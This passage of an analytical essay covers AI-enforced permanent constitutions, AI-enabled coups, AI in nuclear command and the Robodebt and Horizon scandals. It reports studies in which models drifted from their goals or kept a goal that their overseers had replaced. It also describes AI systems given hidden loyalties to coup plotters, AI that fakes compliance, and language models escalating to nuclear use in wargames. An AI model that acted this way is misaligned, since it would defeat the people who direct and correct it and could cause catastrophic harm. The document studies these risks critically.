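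MacAskill thinks a permanent regime might not need enforcement. If rulers could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and eventually of children, they could create citizens who sincerely supported them and might never complain, even if an appeals office stayed open.

### Error correction and majority votes

A regime that wants to last for a million years has to keep its constitution and its AI systems intact for that long. Computers can do this by storing information more than once. In the simplest scheme, a computer stores each 0 or 1 three times. At each check, it goes by the majority and repairs any copy that differs, so errors do not build up. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies flip between checks. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in that time, the chance of a wrong majority is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. Adding copies reduces the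 risk exponentially, and error-correcting codes can do the same with less storage.

A similar method protects calculations. Several machines carry out each step, and the next step uses the most common result. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, which is practical even when *w* is enormous.

Error correction guards against failing disks and stray radiation. But a system's goals can also change as it processes accurate information on working hardware. Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies, one of which extends majority voting from bits to judgments. Many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds would decide the same question independently, and the institution would follow the majority.

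Suppose there are five copies, and each has a 0.1 probability of having drifted so that it gives the wrong answer. If they drift independently, the probability that at least three are wrong is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single copy. Eleven copies bring it down to about 0.03%.

If there is also a 2% chance that all the copies share a flaw, perhaps because their trainers misunderstood one clause of the constitution, the probability of a wrong majority becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 2.8%. With eleven copies it is about 2.03%. Adding more copies cannot bring it below 2%, because copies that share a flaw all vote the same way.

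Finnveden and colleagues recommend the vote only against drift that is effectively random, so they would accept this arithmetic. It limits their proposal more if AI models often share flaws, and tests of existing models suggest that they do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

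Using different makes of AI seems an obvious solution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with pairs of models that judged the same claims. If the two accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

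Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, and 3.7% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. In the experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another measure, that share rose slightly, and the models' accuracy mattered more overall than whether they came from different families.

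These tests involved questions of fact, and a future institution could spend far more on finding flaws than today's researchers do. But copies of a single system have the same training, so they probably share more flaws than models from different companies do. Restoring the original from storage does not fix a shared flaw, since the original has it too.

### When the original is wrong

The checks that remove a corrupted successor would also remove one that had found a real mistake in the constitution. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that drift is hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to new information. In one of their tests, the original, less-informed AI is given a fair summary of its successor's reasoning. If the original is confident that the successor has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the institution treats this as drift.

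This gives the party that knows less a veto over the one that knows more. MacAskill's comparison with Madison illustrates the danger. Madison enslaved people, and the Constitution of 1787 protected slavery, which Americans ended through a civil war and an amendment. If a court had been bound to ask Madison's ghost what the text meant, and loyal machines had enforced his answer, the war could not have been won and ending slavery would have depended entirely on the amendment procedure.

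An institution could go further and refuse to look for mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if an argument caused trouble for its AI systems, the institution could use weaker systems to recognize the argument and keep the others from seeing it. It could even stop progress in philosophy. Values that would not withstand scrutiny could then survive because nobody examined them. Finnveden and colleagues say an institution could do this, but hope that few would.

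Under an AI-enforced constitution, a citizen might still easily contest a single decision, and the system could correct a mistake in a file within seconds. Changing the underlying rule would depend on whether the drafters had included a way to amend it and whether the AI interpreted that clause as they intended. Withdrawing the AI's authority would be hardest, because the scattered copies and loyal robots exist to prevent it.

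### How much the argument claims

Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue that such an institution is feasible, and say little about whether anyone will build it. They are most confident that information could be preserved and that an already dominant institution could be defended. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the intended goals, but know of no convincing reason why total stability would be impossible. Barring an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

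Their case for defense against enemies assumes a "dominant institution", whose military and economic power nobody can contest. It might come about if most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. This is a very large assumption, since no state has ever had such power over the whole world. MacAskill relaxes it somewhat. A single country could set up an AI-enforced constitution at home and keep it indefinitely if it kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also have AI systems enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey it.

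MacAskill also thinks that rulers could reach permanence in stages. A government that was very likely to stay in power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For example, suppose the government has a 5% risk of losing power in each period, and the periods start at 10 years and double in length each time. Ten periods cover 10,230 years, and the government has about a 60% chance of surviving them all. If it instead ran a 5% risk every 10 years, it would have practically no chance of lasting that long.

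But a government that faces a constant risk of losing power in each period will still fall eventually. To have a good chance of lasting forever, it must also keep reducing the risk. If the risk halves each period, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, the chance that the government never loses power is about 90%. The main dispute is whether AI could reduce the risk this steadily, which no government in history has done.

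### Could the AI be made to obey, and to go on obeying?

Nobody yet knows how to reliably give a highly capable AI system a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this alignment problem, because the AI would not have to be smarter than people and its values could differ a little from those of its creators. They add that a dominant institution could check its systems with slow and expensive methods, because it could ban any faster rival.

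Only a power that has already won has that last advantage. A power that is still competing has the usual reasons to hurry, and it may reach dominance with AI systems that it has not checked carefully. Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, that a capable AI would treat imposed rules as outside constraints and learn to pretend to comply. But Finnveden and colleagues expect that a failure of alignment would be more likely to leave misaligned AI systems in charge than to return the world to human politics.

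Even a well-aligned system might change as it learns. Menon, Saebo and colleagues tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), using a simulated stock-trading job. They told AI models to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed them to favor companies with low emissions. All the models except GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then gave the other models GPT-4o-mini's record after it had drifted and asked them to take over. Several that had withstood the direct pressure continued the drift. Across the main experiments, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

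The plan to reload an unchanged original has a problem, because the original needs a briefing before it can judge a changed world, and that briefing must come from the successors it is supposed to check. Finnveden and colleagues suggest running many copies, giving each a different summary, and letting them compare what they were told. That should help if at least some of the summaries are sound.

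Menon and colleagues also tested whether models adapt when the people in charge legitimately change the goal. Partway through a run, the researchers replaced the instruction to seek profit with one to reduce emissions. Two of the models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently kept seeking profit. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the experiments show that AI systems can drift from a goal they should keep, and can also keep pursuing a goal after it has been replaced.

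Some constitutions may be harder to preserve than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents were much more likely to break an instruction that conflicted with values they held strongly, such as security and privacy. A regime that trained its own AI could choose those values too, so this is mainly an obstacle to imposing a constitution on an AI that others have built.

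An institution that feared drift above all else could stop its systems from learning by halting technological and social change. This option is why Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth. Most governments would presumably reject such complete stagnation.

### Would rivals or second thoughts prevent it?

The economist Robin Hanson raises other objections in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change. Software does not age either, but people keep altering it, and it stops working properly as the systems around it change. Immortal beings could also go on competing with each other. Hanson concludes that MacAskill's scenario requires one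 AI or organization to get far ahead of everyone else, and he doubts that this will happen.

The point about software is weaker than it looks, because people change software to make it do something new, and a ruler who wanted to keep a program unchanged could store it with error correction. But Hanson is right that the program would still have to cope with a changing world, so the ruler would need to control much of that world too. The objection therefore depends on whether anyone could become dominant. AI progress has sped up since Hanson wrote in 2022, which makes a sudden lead more plausible, but fast progress alone does not produce a lead if several competitors are speeding up together.

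Finnveden and colleagues say that perhaps almost nobody would build an ultra-stable institution with a goal that its founders could not revise.

However, nobody may ever face the choice in that form. If AI made wars and upheavals much more frequent, leaders might invest in stability to survive the next few decades. Once they had paid for worldwide monitoring and continuous checks on important AI systems, they might find it cheap to extend the arrangement. MacAskill adds that leaders who expected to live for centuries would have a selfish reason to extend it, and that leaders with ideals would fear what their opponents might do with power. At each stage, leaders could still reverse course but would have some reason not to.

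Refusal also has to be widespread to work. If a small group could set up such an order on its own, everyone else's refusal would not stop it.

### How a small group could do it

Kulveit and colleagues warned that automation would free rulers from their dependence on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse. Tom Davidson, a critic of their wider argument, examined with Finnveden and Rose Hadshar how a small group could exploit that independence. Their Forethought paper, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argues that AI more capable than top human experts could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy.

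"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three developments that would make a coup easier. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could build AI systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve that person. A few people could also keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons development. The paper identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely plotters.

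In one of their scenarios, nobody needs to plan a coup at the start. During a crisis, a military buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that they follow orders. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

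Davidson and colleagues expect such a ruler to be unusually secure. Strikes would achieve little if AI did the work, and the ruler could eventually replace even the people who had helped with the coup. The group could then use AI systems to preserve its goals far into the future, as *AGI and Lock-in* describes. If its country was already far ahead in AI, it would not need the major powers to agree in advance.

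According to the paper, precautions could make the risk of a coup very low. It recommends that companies forbid their AI systems to help with coups, have outsiders examine those systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several independent bodies. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person can command enough of it to take over.

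A robot army that refuses illegal orders would be a modest version of a constitution enforced by AI. It would protect citizens from a president who wanted to rule by force. It would also have to decide what the law required in a constitutional crisis, when courts and politicians disagreed. Someone must therefore be able to correct its understanding of the law, and the safeguards must restrain that person too.

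### The case for locking some things in

Ordinary constitutions make some rules hard to change, often for good reasons. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to protect basic human rights for a very long time. Many groups would also agree that certain disasters, such as the use of a weapon that could end civilization, must not happen even once. People cannot learn from them and try again, so the usual argument for keeping every rule open to revision is weaker for rules against such disasters. Some stability may even be needed to stop a worse regime from making itself permanent.

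The most attractive version would stay fixed except for changes from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. For instance, an AI system might prevent coups and election fraud but leave all other laws to the voters. A majority might then vote to switch the system off. If it complies, a would-be dictator needs to win only one election. If it refuses, voters can no longer withdraw the power they delegated. As a compromise, the drafters could require a large majority in several successive votes, or set a date on which the arrangement lapses unless people renew it, but each option gives up some protection.

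A narrow rule may also need a powerful enforcer. To maintain a weapons ban forever, the AI would have to detect secret laboratories everywhere and defeat anyone who tried to disable it. An AI that powerful could enforce many other rules. Hanson makes a similar criticism of MacAskill's hope that humanity might spend centuries reflecting before committing to anything permanent. A central power able to hold back competition for that long could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

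The most practical use of AI enforcement may be to make promises binding. States often fail to reach agreements that would benefit both sides because neither trusts the other to keep its word. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that "treaty bots" could verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties. Such a treaty need not last forever, and both sides could agree in advance on how to end it.

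They also note that a country could use AI to commit itself irrevocably to retaliating against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation would hurt the country too. Such a threat might deter an attacker because nobody could withdraw it, but nobody could stop the retaliation either if the system mistook a false alarm for an attack.

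## AI in nuclear command: minutes to question a decision that cannot be undone

Decades before modern AI, the Soviet Union built something close to a retaliatory threat that nobody could withdraw. Nuclear command also provides the clearest example of a physically irreversible decision. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile once it has left its silo, although a president can recall bombers. Anyone who wants to question a missile launch has to do so beforehand and may have only minutes.

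### From warning to launch

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. American satellites can detect the heat of its engines within about a minute. Crews at warning centers then have a few minutes to judge whether the signal is real, and officers have to reach the president, describe the attack and set out the options. If the president orders a launch, missile crews need a few more minutes to authenticate and carry out the order. Public estimates commonly put the president's decision time at about ten minutes. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which might leave almost no time to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

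Part of this hurry comes from policy. An enemy can easily find missiles in silos, so a president who waits for the first explosion may lose them. Submarines at sea are much harder to destroy, so a government that relies on them can wait to find out whether an attack is real. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. But a government with submarines still has a reason to hurry, since a strike on the capital could kill the people entitled to order a response.

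While the deadline stands, automation looks attractive because software that shortens the analysis gives the president more time to decide. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that early-warning systems are already semi-automated, and AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. But an officer might have used the time saved to look at the sensor readings, so the president may have longer to consider a summary that fewer people have checked. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems without adequate guardrails.

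### What Petrov knew

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer signaled a missile launch from the United States, then four more. U.S.-Soviet relations were very tense, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

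Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the computer. He had been taught to expect an American first strike with hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. The satellite system was new, and Petrov, an engineer by training, did not fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although they could not have detected missiles still below the horizon. Even so, he later said he had put the odds of a false alarm at about even.

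Some invented numbers show how much the first reason could matter. Suppose that on a given day in a crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000, that the system detects 99% of real attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. After an alarm, the odds of a real attack are

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.099,

or a probability of about 9%. Now suppose that only 1% of real attacks would begin with five missiles, but half of false alarms would look like that. The odds fall by a factor of 50, and the probability drops to about 0.2%. A president might still find 1 in 500 frightening, but it is a poor reason to start a nuclear war.

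The satellites could not have provided this correction, because it depended on knowing how Americans would fight. Independent sensors can also help correct a false warning. In November 1979, a training exercise loaded into an American warning computer made it show a massive Soviet attack, and officers found the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly.

Historians disagree about how close Petrov's alarm came to causing a war. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors would probably have wanted confirmation from radar. Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that he is still presumably the kind of person people have in mind when they call for a human in the loop. But Petrov had grounds for doubt that did not come from the computer. An officer who sees only a combined assessment, with no count of missiles and no separate radar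 picture, would have the same right to object but much less evidence to judge by.

### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union put its Perimeter system into service in 1985. The best-documented part is a set of command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to other missiles. They were meant to get an order through even if an attack had destroyed the usual headquarters and communications. In 2011 the commander of Russia's strategic missile forces said Perimeter was still on duty.

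Most of what outsiders know about how the Perimeter system operates comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it. In his account, the leadership activates the system during a crisis. If its sensors then detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it loses contact with the General Staff, authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker, who can launch the command rockets.

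Others have described a system that can launch with nobody in the bunker, hence the nickname "Dead Hand." Yarynich said the Soviet military had considered full automation and rejected it. Russia has not published enough to show which account is correct or how the system works today.

A system like Perimeter gives an enemy less reason to try to kill a country's leaders before they can respond, because retaliation will follow anyway. The leaders also have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because their country can still retaliate if they wait and the warning proves real. Perimeter could therefore have given leaders more time for judgment before an attack by partly automating the decision to retaliate after one. Automation may also make a threat more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats appeared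 to gain credibility because people had less control over them.

But a threat deters only enemies who know about it, and the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. During the Cold War, the system presumably served mainly to reassure the Soviet leadership. Once deterrence has failed, retaliation would kill millions of people without saving the country, so the officers in the bunker might refuse to order it. That possibility slightly weakens the threat, but removing the officers would also remove the last people who could notice that the sensors were wrong.

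### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can observe how AI would behave in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use games instead. Payne, of King's College London, had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

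At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that can destroy a country. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Gemini chose one deliberately, and GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the game randomly turned a lesser attack into a larger one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

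GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different crisis stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. Still, the result is worrying for nuclear command, where time is always short, because the model would have seemed cautious if tested only without deadlines.

The rules help explain some of this aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes this design and the random accidents, and argues that press coverage was much more alarming than the games justified. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that wargames exist to study human judgment, so games between language models reveal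 little about how people would behave. They suspect that the models escalate because they learned from writing on nuclear strategy, which contains much more on threats and resolve than on how to accept defeat. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found less escalation. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. These were single multiple-choice questions, with no opponent and no territory to win, so the contrast with Payne's games suggests that the format strongly affects what models choose. Neither study had people answer the same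 questions for comparison.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and got the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. A president with ten minutes to decide might ask the software only once, and so would not see that its answer can change.

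*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language a model reasons in can change its advice. In one scenario, a country that was already winning could destroy an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. Given the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The scenario was artificial, since launching guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate, and several other models launched almost every time in any language. Still, the result shows that advice on whether to launch a nuclear strike can depend on a setting that the person receiving it is unlikely to check.

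These experiments give good reason to run repeated tests, under time pressure, on any model that advises on a crisis. They do not measure the chance that AI will start a nuclear war, because they used general-purpose models without the data, instructions and safeguards of a military system. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

### What governments have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement. The one-sentence statement is a political commitment,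 so either country could abandon it without breaking a legal obligation. It does not define human control or provide for inspections.

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some such promise, all except Israel and North Korea. They have been less willing to accept terms set by others. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control and oversight of AI in nuclear command. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favor, 9 against and 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution and that the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

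Donald Trump and Xi appear to have reached a broader agreement in November 2026, covering conventional as well as nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", and it could describe a person who presses a button after reading a one-line summary. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that the broad principle needs to be turned into operational safeguards.

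### Launching the missiles or shaping the choice

People could lose control because an AI system launches weapons itself, or because it determines what the decision-maker sees. The promises mostly address the first risk, which also seems less likely because leaders have strong reasons of their own to prevent it. Torges (2026) observes in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that nuclear states have an incentive to build safeguards that prevent launches without a genuine order, because such safeguards protect the commander's authority. Leaders are much less keen on safeguards that let others check the commander's own orders.

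No comparable self-interest protects a leader from a misleading summary. Suppose that software combines the satellite and radar data, reports an attack with "97% confidence" and offers three forms of retaliation. It leaves out the fact that there are only five missiles and the option to wait. The president chooses one of the three, so a human has made the decision, as the 2024 statement requires, even though the software has largely determined it.

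Militaries can reach this point through a series of sensible improvements that each save time or reduce errors. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and a deadline of a few minutes is unlikely to make them check it more carefully.

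This view faces two good objections. The first is that a government may automate much of a launch if it fears losing its leaders, as Perimeter shows, and a state with a small, vulnerable arsenal might be tempted to go further. An automatic launch would also be worse, because nobody would be left to object. The second is that AI could make false alarms easier to spot. Well-designed software might show the officer on duty that five missiles make no sense as a first strike, which would have helped Petrov. But officers would need to see the underlying readings and have at least one source of information that does not pass through the same software.

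The people who would die in a nuclear war have no way to contest the decision to launch, and the few officials who can contest it have only minutes. Governments can do far more in peacetime. They can abandon plans that require launching before the first incoming warhead explodes, and take software out of the warning system if they still have crews trained to read the sensors without it.

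## Robodebt and Horizon: computer outputs that people had to disprove

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple division, the British Post Office's Horizon system kept branch accounts, and neither used modern AI. In both cases, officials treated the computer's output as true until someone disproved it, and the benefit claimants and subpostmasters who had to disprove it seldom had the evidence. Most of them lost, even though they had months or years to dispute the figures, far longer than any president would have to question a missile warning.

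### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a claimant earns each fortnight. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services took claimants' income figures from the tax office and spread them evenly over a longer period, often a whole year. It compared the result with what claimants had reported. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains how the department used this method, called income averaging, to find supposed overpayments.

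Suppose a woman has no work for 13 fortnights and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and works for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. She reports everything correctly. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she earned nothing.

Now take a simplified benefit rule (the real one was more complicated), under which the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. For an income of *y*, the reduction is

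*r*(*y*) = 0.5 × max(0, *y* − 100).

Her real income while she was claiming was zero, so the correct reduction is zero. With an assumed income of A$1,000, the reduction is A$450, and she appears to have been entitled to only A$100 a fortnight. Over the 13 fortnights of her claim, the system invents a debt of

13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850.

She received A$7,150 in benefits, all of it lawfully, and the government now wants 82% of it back.

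Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It failed for people who moved in and out of work, who are also the most likely to need benefits. An expert witness to the later Royal Commission made this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, and added that students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years do not coincide. A student who finishes a course in December and starts a job in January spends half of an Australian tax year studying and half of it earning.

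### Who had to prove what

A mismatch with tax records is a reasonable cause to check someone's file. Before Robodebt, officials could investigate a mismatch by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the claimant had to explain it. If her explanation was not good enough, the department decided that she owed the money. It could then deduct the debt from her later benefits, or take it from her tax refund or bank account.

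APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme covered supposed overpayments from as early as the 2010–11 financial year. A person who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job five years earlier, perhaps at a café that had since closed. Someone who had moved house might never have seen the letter. The scheme billed people who had lost their payslips as well as people who had been overpaid, because it could not distinguish between them.

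According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, so nearly nine in ten paid at least part of what was claimed. The average claim was about A$4,100, but the department twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who later led the class action, for more than A$14,000, as Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

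### Legal warnings and tribunal rulings

The government had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required officials to consider what a person actually earned each fortnight. A policy adviser there warned that averaging could produce incorrect debts. In February 2015, officials told the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation.

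The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Claimants could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports "numerous" rulings against averaging by the tribunal's first tier. But these rulings did not bind the department in other cases, and the tribunal did not publish them, so claimants had no good way to learn that the argument had worked for someone else. The department could have appealed to the second tier, which did publish its decisions, but it accepted its losses and kept sending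 letters.

People could contest a single Robodebt debt but not the rule behind it. Robodebt shows how an agency can protect a bad rule by conceding to the few people who appeal. This costs little if most people never appeal, as is usual (US Medicare is another example).

The government nearly avoided a Federal Court ruling with the same tactic. In 2019, Victoria Legal Aid brought test cases for Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato. After Masterton sued, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The department also dropped nearly all of its claim against Amato, but it had already taken her tax refund, and she still wanted interest on the money. That November, the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis, and the court declared this in its orders. A few days earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based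 only on averaging.

### What the Royal Commission found

A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. The commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents, according to the preface to its report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It concluded that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

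It also found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, nearly three years before it ended. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the advice about legislation had changed. She also found that Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services from 2016, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Both men rejected the findings.

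The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog, examined the scheme and published a report in 2017, but the Royal Commission found that officials had obtained the report by deception. An overseer who depends on an agency for the facts can end up protecting the agency, because a mild report makes later complaints look unfounded.

The government settled the class action in 2021 for about A$112 million, in addition to refunding money it had taken. The Royal Commission later made public many papers that had not been available to the claimants' lawyers. These papers suggested that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two claimants therefore asked to appeal against the settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus costs. No court has tried the allegations against the officials.

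The court approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026. People whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Those who paid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss that qualifies for compensation. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the rest by July 2028. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Department of Social Services promises that the government will not take the compensation to recover other debts.

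Victims again had to act to protect themselves. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told them to register by March 6, 2026, or lose their right to claim, although the court later accepted forms received by mid-May. About 125,000 people registered. The first settlement had not required registration, and one person objected that poor and marginalized people were the least likely to realize that they now had to sign up.

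Robodebt refunds and compensation have together come to well over A$1 billion, so the scheme's mistakes eventually cost the government most of what it had hoped to save. But taxpayers paid for them years later, which probably did little to deter the people who designed the scheme.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Subpostmasters run most of Britain's local post offices. They are usually self-employed, and under their contracts the Post Office could make them repay money missing from a branch. From 1999 the Post Office moved their accounts onto Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu built and ran. Faults in Horizon sometimes made it look as if money was missing when none was. The Post Office could also investigate and prosecute subpostmasters itself, although it was the supposed victim.

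A change in English law made the Horizon cases easier for prosecutors to win. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, considered this a needless burden because it thought most computer errors were easy to detect or came from wrongly entered data. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the Commission's conclusions incorrect. According to the Law Gazette, Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from 2000. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office supported the repeal.

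Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The legal commentator David Allen Green explains in *Computer says guilty* (2023) that when Horizon showed a shortfall, the court could accept that money was missing unless the accused subpostmaster showed that the system had gone wrong.

The fact that most computers work most of the time is not enough to justify the presumption, as some invented figures show. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week and Horizon creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000. That makes about 62 false shortfalls a year. If 40 real thefts also occur each year, about 61% of the branches with money apparently missing have done nothing wrong. A witness could truthfully tell the jury that Horizon gets 99.99% of balances right. But investigators pick out the branches with shortfalls,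 so the jury needs to know how often a shortfall is false.

### Why defendants could not rebut it

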